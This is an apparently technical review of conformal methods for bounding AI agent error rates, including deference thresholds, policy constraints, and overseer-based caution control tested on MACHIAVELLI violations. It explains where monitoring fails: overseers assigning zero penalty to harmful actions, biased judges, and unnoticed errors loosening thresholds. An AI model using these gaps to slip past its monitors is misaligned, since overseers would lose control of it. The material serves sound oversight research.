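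In the airfoil test, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on unshifted data, using only as many calibration cases as the effective sample size. The results varied about as much as those of the weighted method, which supports the formula. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) weights past agent runs by their similarity to the current one and advises treating a threshold as fragile when the effective sample size is small.

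The smallest error budget the rule can meet follows a different formula. In the example, a new case with a weight of 10 takes up 10/1,910 of the total weight, or 0.52%, before the rule counts any errors. With a budget of 0.5%, the agent would therefore have to defer every such case, as it would with only 190 equally weighted calibration cases. Inputs that have become much more common since calibration get the largest weights, so they are the hardest to certify.

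### Inputs missing from the calibration data

The guarantee also requires that every kind of input in deployment could have occurred in calibration. If an app adds a feature that no calibration case involves, the likelihood ratio for its screens has a zero in the denominator, so the weight is infinite. The new case then accounts for all of the total weight, and the rule defers it. Deferring is the right decision because the calibration data contain no information about such cases.

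Estimated weights can undo this protection. In the airfoil test, one type of classifier gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, and the resulting infinite weights caused numerical problems. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore restricted the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which limits the weight to 99. Suppose a phone agent used the same limit and had 1,000 calibration cases, each with a weight of 1. A completely unfamiliar case would have a weight of 99, or 9% of the total weight of 1,099. Adding the six errors in band A would bring the share to 105/1,099, or 9.6%. That is within a 10% budget, so the agent would carry out the unfamiliar action if its score fell in band A. A developer who limits the weights should therefore have a separate rule that defers unfamiliar inputs.

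### A bound for unknown shifts

Often nobody knows the likelihood ratio, or the shift affects outcomes as well as inputs. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculated how far the error rate can then rise above the budget. The developer chooses a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data. The error rate then exceeds alpha by at most

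(w_1 d_1 + … + w_n d_n) / (1 + w_1 + … + w_n).

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of the data in their original order and their distribution after calibration case i and the new case swap places. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. If the data are exchangeable, the swap doesn't change the distribution, so every d_i is zero. If the cases are independent, d_i is at most 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

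In the example with harder tasks, the distance between the two mixes is 0.3, because 30% of the actions have moved to a riskier band. With equal weights, the bound on overall risk is about 5% + 51% = 56%. Barber and colleagues prove that comparing the scores that enter the calibration is enough, without comparing the full cases. Since right actions never add a loss, only the frequency and scores of wrong actions matter here. That reduces the distance to 0.083 and the bound to about 21%. The actual risk is 7.1%, so even the better bound is very loose.

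*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller than total variation. In one example, the new bound allowed an interval with guaranteed 90% coverage in large samples, which the old bound did not allow at any setting.

A developer cannot calculate either distance from the calibration data, because both depend on outcomes in deployment. In the example with the redesigned app, the distance is 0.042 (60% of the actions times 7 percentage points), but the inputs look the same as before, so an estimate from unlabelled data would be zero. A developer with enough new labels to estimate the distance could recalibrate on them instead. If conditions drift over time, the distance involves the distribution of the next case, which nobody has observed.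 Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is useful only with some prior knowledge of the data, and that without further assumptions nobody can tell in advance whether the error rate will rise or fall.

The bound can still help in choosing weights. Suppose conditions drift slowly, so that the distributions of consecutive cases are at most 0.0001 apart. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the error rate could exceed the budget by up to 10 percentage points. If each case instead has 99% of the weight of the one after it, that maximum excess falls to about 2 points. In a test on Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while a version that weighted recent data more heavily stayed close to the target.

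But those declining weights never add up to more than 99, no matter how long the history is, so the new case always carries at least 1% of the total weight. The agent could therefore never meet an error budget below 1%. A system that learns quickly whether its actions were right can instead adjust the threshold from live feedback.

### Shift that the agent causes

Some shifts come from the developer's own changes. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, studied protein engineers who train a model on measured proteins and then use it to propose better ones. They call the resulting change *feedback covariate shift*, which arises in three steps:

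1. The researcher draws training cases independently from one distribution.
2. The training data determine a new distribution of inputs, for example through a model that favours proteins with high predicted brightness.
3. The new input comes from this distribution, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

The last step is plausible for proteins because nature determines how bright a given protein is. Unlike in ordinary covariate shift, the new input depends on the training data. To weight each case, the researcher has to calculate how likely the design procedure would have been to propose that case after training on all the others. This generally means retraining the model many times, although some simple models allow shortcuts. The researcher can instead keep the calibration cases out of training, which makes them independent of the new input and reduces the problem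 to ordinary covariate shift.

The designers know the new distribution because they chose it, and they often know the old one too. When they know both, they can calculate the weights exactly, without a classifier. An agent's developer can do the same if they can compute the probability of each action under both the old and new versions of the agent.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), an earlier paper led by Drew Prinster, extended the weights to many rounds in which each round's data influence the next. The guarantee holds for any distribution, but calculating the weights requires knowing that distribution. The exact weights also require a sum over every order in which the cases could have arrived, and ten cases have 3.6 million possible orders.

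These methods measure uncertainty for a version of the agent that someone has already chosen. A developer might also want to use the calibration data to choose the version. As with thresholds, picking the boldest candidate that looks safe would favour candidates that looked safe by luck.

### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues address this problem with conformal policy control, published in 2026. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. The method starts with a safe policy, whose risk the developer assumes is within the budget, and a new policy trained to perform better. It then limits how much more often the agent may take an action than the safe policy would. For each action, the constrained policy uses

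min(new probability, β × safe probability),

and rescales the results to add up to 1. A small β gives the safe policy and a large one gives the new policy.

Suppose an agent can respond to an email by asking the user first, saving a draft, or sending a reply at once. These actions break the user's rules 1%, 5% and 40% of the time, respectively.

| Policy | Ask first | Save a draft | Send at once | Risk |
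|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.8% |
| β = 1 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 3.5% |
| β = 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 4.8% |
| β = 5 | 36% | 55% | 9% | 6.7% |
| New | 20% | 30% | 50% | 21.7% |

In practice, nobody knows the risks in the last column, so the procedure estimates them from the safe policy's record:

1. Run the safe policy and record which actions broke the rules. Use part of this record to train the new policy and keep the rest for calibration.
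2. List candidate values of β, from smallest to largest.
3. For each one, weight every calibration case by how much more likely its action is under the constrained policy than under the policy that produced it.
4. Give the agent's next action the largest weight found among sample actions from the new policy, and assume that it breaks the rules.
5. Stop at the first β whose weighted risk exceeds the budget, and use the one before it.

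At β = 2, the next action has a weight of 5, because the constrained policy sends immediately five times as often as the safe policy. With 1,000 calibration cases that match the true rates, the weighted risk is (47.5 + 5)/1,005, or 5.2%. A budget of 5% would therefore require a slightly smaller β.

To apply the limit, the agent can draw an action from the new policy and keep it with probability β × (the action's probability under the safe policy) / (its probability under the new policy), or always if this exceeds 1. If the agent rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 2, it keeps 4% of the proposals to send immediately, 60% of the drafts and every proposal to ask first. Developers can therefore change the risk budget without retraining either policy.

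The guarantee is in expectation. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most

alpha + max(alpha, 1 − alpha) × ε,

where ε measures the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration case replaces another. With a 20% budget and an ε of 5%, the limit is 24%. The theorem also assumes the exact weights, which take too long to compute. Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all past data as draws from a single mixture of the earlier policies, and they estimate the largest weight from samples. The procedure that people can actually run therefore doesn't have the full guarantee.

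The method also assumes a stationary environment, in which the agent keeps receiving the same mix of requests and each action has the same chance of breaking the rules as before. It corrects for changes in the agent's own choices, but not for a redesigned app or a new group of users. Prinster and colleagues say that if the requests shift, the developer may have to recalibrate or accept some excess risk.

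The safe policy also restricts what the agent can learn to do. If the safe policy never takes an action, β times that action's probability is zero, so the constrained policy never takes it either. An agent that always defers would therefore be useless as a starting point, because its record contains no information about acting.

### Tests of conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments. The first, on medical questions, involved no shift in the agent's behaviour and tested their related method for setting thresholds when the loss is not monotone. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into separate claims, and the method removed claims whose confidence scores fell below the threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. The method kept this share, averaged over 25 random splits, within each of 20 budgets from 0.5% to 10%.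 It also retained at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test*, which offers a stronger guarantee, and as conformal risk control with worst-case losses.

The next experiment used the full policy method in active learning, where a model chooses which cases to have labelled. The data covered robot arms, airfoil noise and medical spending. The model started with 48 cases and added ten more, preferring those it was least sure about. This led it towards forbidden cases, because the researchers had marked unusual cases as likely to be forbidden. With a 20% budget, the method kept the rate of forbidden choices under control while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without any control. Forbidden cases had slightly noisier labels, which may explain a little of this benefit.

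In the last experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters had to improve sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task modelled on protein design. Some pairs of neighbouring symbols were forbidden, and any sequence containing one was worthless. Without control, the share of forbidden sequences quickly rose above 80% during training. Conformal policy control kept that share at the chosen budget while the sequences still improved. With budgets above 60%, the controlled model slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on forbidden sequences. Performance was also similar or better with control in an additional test on a two-dimensional search problem with a 40% budget.

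In these simulations, each forbidden sequence only wastes an attempt, so avoiding some of them saves effort, and a budget above 60% is reasonable. An agent that sends emails or moves money would need a far smaller budget, which would keep it much closer to the safe policy and leave less room for improvement.

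## Thresholds that adjust while the agent runs, 2021 to 2026

Reweighting can't correct for an app redesign that makes familiar actions riskier. But if the agent soon learns which of its actions were wrong, it can adjust its threshold as it works. The simplest methods assume almost nothing about how conditions change, but they limit only the average error rate over a long stream of actions.

### Adaptive conformal inference

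Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the idea for prediction sets. Their method makes the sets larger after one misses the right answer and slightly smaller after each one that contains it. For an agent that can defer, the equivalent rule is

q_(t+1) = q_t + η × (alpha − loss_t),

where q_t is the deference threshold at step t and η is the step size. The loss is 1 if the agent accepted an action that turned out wrong, and 0 otherwise. With a 5% budget and a step size of 0.01, the threshold falls by 0.0095 after an accepted error and rises by 0.0005 after any other action, including a deferral. It therefore takes 19 steps without an accepted error to undo the effect of one.

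The proof adds up these movements. Over T actions, all the intermediate thresholds cancel, which leaves

accepted errors / T = alpha + (q_1 − q_(T+1)) / (ηT).

The average can therefore exceed alpha only to the extent that the threshold has fallen, and there is a limit to how far it can fall. If scores lie between 0 and 1, an agent with a threshold below 0 defers everything. It then makes no accepted errors, so the threshold can only rise. Since a single error lowers the threshold by less than η, it never drops below −η, and

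accepted errors / T ≤ alpha + (q_1 + η) / (ηT).

With a starting threshold of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the extra term is 51/T, or 5.1 percentage points after 1,000 actions and 0.5 points after 10,000. The argument doesn't assume exchangeability or any probability distribution, so it would hold even if an adversary chose each action after seeing the threshold.

For prediction sets, Gibbs and Candès prove that the error rate converges to alpha from both sides, because their method's loosest setting outputs an empty set, which is always wrong. An agent that accepts everything may still be wrong less often than alpha, so in that case the long-run error rate is at most alpha, not necessarily equal to it.

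Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily stock volatility with a target of 90% coverage. It performed well on all 12 stocks they examined, while a fixed setting failed clearly on four, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With their settings, the theorem limits the gap between the average error rate and the target to 181/T after T trading days, so it would take about 18,000 trading days, or 72 years, to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the target. The method did much better than that in practice, although they argue that the bound is close to the worst case just after the start.

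With a larger step size, the bound is tighter and the threshold adapts faster but is less stable. At a step size of 1, one accepted error would lower the agent's threshold from 0.5 to −0.45, and the agent would defer its next nine actions.

### What a long-run average permits

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage on average over the stream as a "weaker guarantee" than the usual one. Part of the weakness is that few errors in one period can offset many in another. Suppose the agent makes no errors in its first 10,000 actions. With the settings above, the threshold climbs from 0.5 to 5.5, although no score exceeds 1. If conditions then change and every action is wrong, the agent makes 474 errors in a row before the threshold falls below 1 and the agent can defer anything. Its average error rate over the whole run is still under 5%.

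A developer can prevent most of this by capping the threshold at 1. The upper bound still holds, because the cap only makes the agent stricter. The agent would still become less strict after a period with few errors, which is more serious when the next error is irreversible.

Deferrals also count as successes in the average, so the bound applies to the overall risk and not the selective risk. Updating the threshold only after accepted actions would, by the same sum, limit the selective risk to alpha plus 51/N after N accepted actions. But once the threshold fell below the lowest score, the agent would accept nothing and the threshold would never move again. The usual rule avoids this because it relaxes the threshold while the agent defers.

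### Conformal decision theory

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from prediction sets to any decision with a setting that adjusts its level of caution, such as the speed of a conveyor belt under a robot arm or the weight a robot's planner puts on avoiding people. The loss can take any value between 0 and 1.

The proof above assumed that deferring stops all errors immediately, but in many systems it doesn't. A moving robot needs time to change course, and an agent halfway through migrating a database may need several steps before anyone can safely take over. Lekeufack and colleagues require only that the system is *eventually safe*, meaning that there is a setting, λ_safe, where the average loss stays within the budget over any K consecutive steps at that setting or a more cautious one. Earlier proofs needed this to hold for K =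 1.

In their notation, a higher λ means bolder decisions. The update is the same as before, and after t steps the average loss is at most

alpha + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

The allowance for slow reactions is small. If the starting value is 0.5 above the safe value and the step size is 0.01, the extra term is 60/t for a system that needs ten steps to become safe and 51/t for a system that needs one step.

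It is harder to know that a safe setting exists. Lekeufack and colleagues say this takes knowledge of the particular domain, and *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which applies the theory to groups of robots, also has to assume that one exists. For an agent that defers, this means assuming that handing over causes no loss. If the reviewer gets 10% of deferred actions wrong and those errors count as loss, no setting is guaranteed to bring the loss down to 5%, so the theorem doesn't apply.

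One of their experiments also shows that an average gives little information about single events. A simulated robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians whose movements were recorded from real people. The controller aimed to keep the robot's *average* distance from the nearest person at two metres or more, but a robot can meet that target and still hit someone. With a high enough step size, the robot avoided collisions and reached its goal faster than a planner based on adaptive conformal inference. When the step size was too low, it reacted too slowly and collided with people.

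### Calibrating an agent's caution

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, used this theory to control how far an AI agent may depart from a safe default. In each situation, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score U. One of them is a baseline, such as deferring or doing nothing. A group of overseers, which can be weaker models, also scores every action. The penalty for an action a is the total amount by which the overseers' scores differ from their scores for the baseline:

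Δ(a) = |q_1(a) − q_1(baseline)| + … + |q_N(a) − q_N(baseline)|.

The system then chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, choosing the baseline if there is a tie. A higher λ now means more caution, so the update has the opposite sign. After a full loss, λ rises by η × (1 − alpha), and after a step with no loss, it falls by η × alpha.

In the earlier email example, the agent's baseline is asking the user first. Suppose asking, saving a draft and sending at once have utilities of 4, 6 and 8, and penalties of 0, 2 and 10.

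| λ | Ask first | Save a draft | Send at once | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Send at once |
| 0.3 | 4 | 5.4 | 5 | Save a draft |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −2 | Ask first |

Overman and Bayati prove that if there are finitely many situations and actions, some finite value of λ makes the system choose the baseline everywhere. Call the smallest such value λ_max. If the baseline never causes a loss, the system is eventually safe with K equal to 1, and after n actions the average loss is at most

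alpha + ((λ_max − λ_0)/η + 1) / n,

where λ_0 is the starting value. If the email example were the only situation, λ_max would be 1. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, the extra term would be 11/n. They also show that the dependence on this starting gap is unavoidable for this kind of update. For example, if a harmful action looks better than the baseline until λ reaches 1, an agent with a 5% budget takes it 11 times in a row before switching.

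The proof assumes that every action other than the baseline has a penalty above zero. If all the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, its penalty is zero and no amount of caution blocks it. A very small penalty is also a problem. If sending at once had a penalty of 0.04 instead of 10, λ_max would be 100 and the bound would be useless for the first 1,000 actions. The overseers' quality therefore matters a great deal, even though the long-run limit doesn't depend on it. Because the penalty uses absolute differences, the system also discourages actions that the overseers consider safer than the baseline.

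They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based adventure games with labels for harm, deception and other ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. Each result for *Hero of Kendrickstone* is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
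| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates are close to their targets, much closer than the theorem requires. Even if λ_max were only 0.8, the bound would allow an excess of 9 percentage points after 100 steps. Rewards rose with the violation target. At a 15% target, the agent earned a similar reward to the agent without oversight, with about 40% fewer violations. The reported margins on the rewards are 7 to 13 points, so its small advantage in reward is weak evidence of a real difference. In a separate test on code editing, the realised rates of harmful edits were also close to their targets.

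The game test was easier than real use in one way, because the baseline was chosen with information that an operator may not have. These games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations, as judged by another set of calls to Sonnet 4.5. The same judgements supplied the loss. An operator who had these judgements could block the actions they flag. The test therefore shows that the controller can steer towards a chosen rate, but not how it would perform with a baseline chosen without such judgements.

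### Guarantees that hold at every moment

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a hospital whose contract allows errors in at most 5% of the answers its medical assistant releases. The hospital checks the error rate continuously, and a cluster of early errors breaches the contract even if the average later recovers. A guarantee on the long-run average is therefore not enough. An ordinary high-probability guarantee is not enough either, because it covers a single threshold computed once. If the hospital computed a new threshold every day from fresh data, with a 5% chance of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure in 20 days would be 64%.

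An anytime-valid guarantee instead has one small probability of failure for the whole stream. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) provides one for a growing calibration set. With high probability, every threshold in the sequence is safe. For monotone losses, the method needs a bound only at the borderline setting, as in Bates and colleagues' work, but the bound has to hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. An operator can recalibrate as often as they like, but the method assumes i.i.d. data, so it doesn't handle distribution shift.

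Khosravi and Huo use a betting argument that can work under some kinds of change. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that fewer than 5% of the actions accepted at a certain threshold are wrong. Each correct action multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + 0.05b and each error multiplies it by 1 − 0.95b, where b is the size of the bet. With b at 0.5, these factors are 1.025 and 0.525. If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average factor is 1, so the game is fair. If the error rate is higher, the gambler loses on average, whatever the size of the bets.

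In a fair or losing game of this kind, the chance of *ever* reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching $20 would finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a game that isn't favourable. An operator can therefore check the balance after every action. If it ever reaches $20, either the threshold is safe or something with a probability of at most 5% has happened.

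With b at 0.5, the gambler needs 122 correct actions in a row to reach $20, and each error adds about 26 to the number of correct actions needed. With b at its maximum of 1/0.95, the gambler needs only 59 in a row, the same number the binomial test requires for a fixed calibration set, but a single error leaves the gambler with nothing.

### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo run a separate bet for each of 15 candidate thresholds. To allow for testing so many, they require a threshold's balance to reach $600 before it passes when delta is 5%. The system uses the loosest threshold that has passed, and defers everything until one does. Unlike the controllers above, this system targets the selective risk.

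The time needed for certification depends on the margin by which the true error rate is below the cap. In the four-band example with a 5% cap, a bet of 0.5 would certify band A after about 590 proposed actions and A and B together after about 920. Adding C raises the error rate to 4.3%, so close to the cap that even the best bet, 0.14, would need about 13,000 actions. Khosravi and Huo's formula gives smaller bets and would take longer, so they start the process with data collected before deployment. They also prove that halving the margin makes certification take about four times as long, and that no other sequential test can avoid this.

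The method makes no assumption of exchangeability, but it does need three others:

- The model and the score must be final before each answer's label arrives. They may change between answers.
- The error rate among accepted answers must never fall when the threshold gets looser.
- The loosest safe threshold must not become stricter over time, or any such drift must stay within a known budget.

The last one is demanding. Suppose the system has certified bands A and B, and an app redesign then raises the error rate in A from 1% to 8%. The selective risk rises from 2.5% to 7.4%, but the version Khosravi and Huo tested never withdraws a certificate, so the agent keeps acting as before. They also offer a version that discards all certificates at fixed times and then needs about 100 to 400 rounds to earn new ones. Adaptive conformal inference would gradually tighten its threshold once its overall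 risk exceeded the budget.

Under these assumptions, they prove that with a probability of at least 1 − 2 × delta, the selective risk at *every* moment is at most alpha plus any drift, plus a margin of roughly

c × √((log(1/delta) + log log N) / N),

where N is the number of accepted answers and c is a constant. Without the constant, the margin is about 7 percentage points for 1,000 accepted answers and 2.3 points for 10,000. The hospital therefore doesn't get quite what its contract demands. No method that sometimes answers could fully guarantee it, because if the first released answer is wrong, the running error rate is 100%.

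Khosravi and Huo ran the method on eight question-answering benchmarks, with ten streams for each of 48 combinations of benchmark and error target. Its error rate stayed within the target in all 480 streams. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model was wrong on 31.5% of all questions. With a 20% target, the method accepted 39.4% of the model's answers, and 11.4% of those were wrong. In another experiment, models continued training between batches of questions, and the error rate stayed within the target in all 100 streams, with targets from 15% to 40%. However, they lengthened those streams by replaying the same answers in shuffled order, which makes them a weaker test of drift.

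They also arranged questions in 16 deliberately difficult orders, with ten streams for each.

| Method | Orders with any violation | Orders in which it accepted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Learn then Test | 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Accepting everything | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

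According to the abstract, Conformal Selective Acting is the only method that both stayed within the limit and kept answering in every case. These results contradict the claim that it kept answering, since the method accepted nothing in more than half of the orders. The comparison also puts adaptive conformal inference at a disadvantage, because that method doesn't guarantee a limit on selective risk at every moment. But it does show that an operator who needs such a limit shouldn't rely on a long-run average.

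The system learns from an automatic verifier, such as a program that checks doses or legal citations. If the verifier can check an answer before release, the operator can withhold every answer that fails. A certified threshold is useful mainly when the verifier's result arrives after the agent has to act.

### Missing, late and mistaken labels

All of these methods need labels that identify wrong actions, but they differ in which labels they need. Adaptive conformal inference and the controllers based on it count a deferral as zero loss, so they only need labels for accepted actions. Those labels can be the hardest to get, because accepted actions are meant to go unchecked. If an error goes unnoticed, the controller counts it as a success and loosens its threshold.

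Conformal Selective Acting also needs labels for deferred cases, because certifying a looser threshold requires checking whether the answers it now withholds would have been right. A human who takes over a task may do it without recording whether the agent's proposal would have worked. Khosravi and Huo note that the method stays valid if the verifier checks only accepted answers, but it can then never move to a looser threshold. If it starts out deferring everything, it will keep doing so. Checking a random sample of all cases avoids this problem, but with a tenth of the labels, certification takes up to about ten times as long.

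Late labels matter less the longer the agent runs. Overman and Bayati prove that if every label arrives within D actions, the bound on the average loss after n actions increases by D/n. With a delay of up to 1,000 actions, the increase is 10 percentage points after 10,000 actions and 1 point after 100,000. During the delay, however, the agent can keep making the same mistake.

The effect of mistaken labels depends on whether the mistakes cancel out. Overman and Bayati show that noise with an average of zero adds a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Random audits produce this kind of noise. If someone checks a random 10% of actions and counts each error found as ten, the estimate is right on average but very noisy. With delta at 5%, the added term is about 12 percentage points after 10,000 actions and 1.2 points after a million.

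A consistent bias never averages out. If a judge misses 30% of errors regardless of type, a controller with a 5% target will keep the measured error rate at 5% while the true rate is about 7.1%. This matters for agents because the judge is often another language model, which may miss the same kinds of errors every time.

### Transfers to a different dataset

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested abrupt changes in conditions on tasks that included picking out names in text and answering factual questions. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for example from news articles to social media posts. The target was 10% average error among accepted outputs. A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the system accepted almost nothing.

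These transfers were demanding, since the models' average error on the new datasets was between 40% and 84% without any deferral. Kotte also reports that the four Qwen models, which account for 11 of the 16 transfers, could not meet a 10% target with a certified threshold even on the original datasets, so the shift can't have caused all the failures.

An adaptive threshold also missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, at each of seven step sizes. This result deserves little weight because the update appears to have the wrong sign. In Kotte's system, a higher score means a more reliable output, and the system accepts outputs that score above the threshold. The printed formula lowers the threshold after an error, so the system accepts more outputs. The main text and the appendix pseudocode give the same update.

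The results suggest that this is more than a misprint. In eight of the transfers, the adaptive system deferred at most 10% of inputs, even though the average error among accepted outputs was 43% to 73%. A rule that held the overall risk near 10% would have had to defer at least a third of the inputs in each case. But Kotte reports that adaptation reduced violations from 15 of 25 to 1 of 25 under a milder shift, which a loosening rule would be unlikely to do. Those figures come from an earlier run, so the code may have changed since, and the appendix doesn't settle the question.

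Kotte also tried an anytime-valid monitor that receives the label of every case, including deferred ones, and accepts an output only at a threshold it has certified. It had no violations in the 16 transfers. On easier streams, where the target was achievable, it accepted 65% to 97% of the outputs.

Kotte attributes the difference to feedback and offers a proof that no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary shift if it receives labels only for accepted outputs. In the proof, an adversary makes the first accepted output wrong, which puts the running error rate at 100%. But the adversary could do the same to a method that receives every label, since the label still arrives after the decision. Labels for deferred cases let a system evaluate a looser threshold before taking the risk of using it, but they can't protect it from a change that begins with the next action.

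## From a single decision to a whole run, 2023 to 2026

Most of the thresholds described so far limit errors per action. But someone who asks an agent to migrate a database cares about the whole run, meaning every step of the task. Even a low error rate per step can spoil most long runs.

### How step errors add up

Suppose steps fail independently and a single failure spoils the run. If each step is 99% reliable, a run of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 95% of 100-step runs to succeed, the error rate per step can be at most about 0.05%, or one error in 2,000 steps.

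In the four-band example, suppose each run consists of 20 actions drawn independently from the usual mix, and every deferred action turns out right.

| Bands accepted | Accepted errors per action | Runs with an accepted error | Runs with a deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6.6% | 74% | 0% |
| A, B, C | 4.1% | 57% | 64% |
| A, B | 2.1% | 35% | 96% |
| A | 0.6% | 11% | Nearly 100% |

The agent that accepts only actions in bands A and B looks fairly safe per action, but it makes an error in a third of its runs and interrupts someone in nearly all of them. If the score can't separate the actions within band A, the agent would have to defer every action to keep 95% of runs free of errors.

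Steps in a real run are rarely independent. Whatever the dependence, the probability that a run contains an error is at least the largest single-step risk and at most the sum of all the step risks. With 100 steps at 1% each, that probability is 63% if the steps are independent, but dependence can put it anywhere between 1% and 100%. It is 1% if the only cause of errors is a login failure that affects one run in 100 and spoils every step of it, and 100% if every run contains exactly one error.

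For two steps, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the probability that both succeed as

p_1 p_2 + ρ √(p_1(1 − p_1) p_2(1 − p_2)),

where p_1 and p_2 are the success rates of the steps and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If both rates are 90%, the run succeeds 81% of the time with no correlation and 85.5% with a correlation of 0.5.

Good confidence estimates for each step aren't enough to determine how often whole runs succeed, either. Lin and colleagues imagine two steps whose success depends on the same coin flip. An agent that reports 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated. Half of the runs succeed if both steps need heads, but none do if one needs heads and the other needs tails. Multiplying the two confidences gives an estimate of 25% in both cases.

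They also measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. For both models they tested, errors clustered in the same runs, so beyond the first few steps, error-free runs were more common than multiplying the step success rates would suggest. Assuming independence may therefore be too pessimistic for real agents, but this evidence comes from one environment. The multiplication also assumes that no error can be repaired, which is wrong for an agent that can repeat a failed search.

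### Why calibrating each step is not enough

Each action changes what the agent sees next. If a developer loosens the threshold, the agent will reach screens that a more cautious version would have avoided, so the recorded steps no longer represent the ones it will meet. This can happen even if the users, tasks and tools stay the same.

The reliability of the score can also change during a run. Lin and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions in up to six steps and estimate at each step its chance of getting the final answer right. The estimates were on average 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating all steps together cut the overall calibration error from 12.5 points to 2.8 but barely changed the gaps at the late steps. Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, so that step had little influence on the average.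 A single threshold fitted to all steps could likewise be too loose late in a run.

One crude solution is to divide the risk budget among the steps. If each of 100 steps has a risk of at most 0.05%, the total is at most 5%, however the steps depend on one another. But conformal risk control with n calibration cases cannot guarantee a risk below 1/(n + 1), so a budget of 0.05% requires at least 1,999 cases for each step position, whereas a 5% budget for whole runs requires only 19 runs. Dividing the budget also doesn't account for how the threshold itself changes later steps.

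### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) showed how to calibrate whole runs while still making a decision at every step. In its system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps for a robot, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to E become the scores. Scoring letters avoids a bias against long sentences, which get lower probabilities because they contain more words.

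For a single decision, the researchers label the right option in 400 scenarios and use split conformal prediction to set the threshold. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. As long as the person answers correctly, the robot picks a wrong option only if the right one scored below the threshold.

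Ren and colleagues use a high-probability guarantee with a delta of 1%. With 400 scenarios and a failure budget of 15%, this requires calibrating for a failure rate of roughly 11%.

For a run with several steps, the researchers use the lowest score that the right option receives at any step as the run's score. If the right options score 0.9, 0.35 and 0.8, the run's score is 0.35. They then calibrate on these run scores, one per run. The lowest score reaches the threshold exactly when every score does, so the robot can build its set of options one step at a time without knowing what comes later.

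This also deals with the problem that actions change later situations. The calibration runs follow the right action at every step. During use, as long as every set so far has included the right option, the robot has taken the right actions, with help where needed, so its situation resembles one from a calibration run. Once a set misses the right option, the run counts as a failure, so what the robot sees afterwards doesn't affect the guarantee. The basic argument assumes one right option per step, but an extension covers several acceptable options.

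Longer runs need a lower threshold. If the scores of the right options are independent between steps, a 15% failure budget puts the threshold at the 15th percentile of these scores for a single decision, the 1.6th for ten steps and the 0.16th for 100. A lower threshold leaves more wrong options in the set, so the robot asks more questions.

### What the robots did

In simulation, Ren and colleagues gave a robot arm ambiguous instructions, such as to move "a few blocks", with a target success rate of 85%. They ran 200 trials for each method and type of ambiguity. KnowNo came closest to the target overall and needed up to 24% less human help than Simple Set, a method that treats the same scores as accurate probabilities.

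These simulated tasks involved only one decision. The whole-run version controlled a real arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, with a target of 75%.

| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
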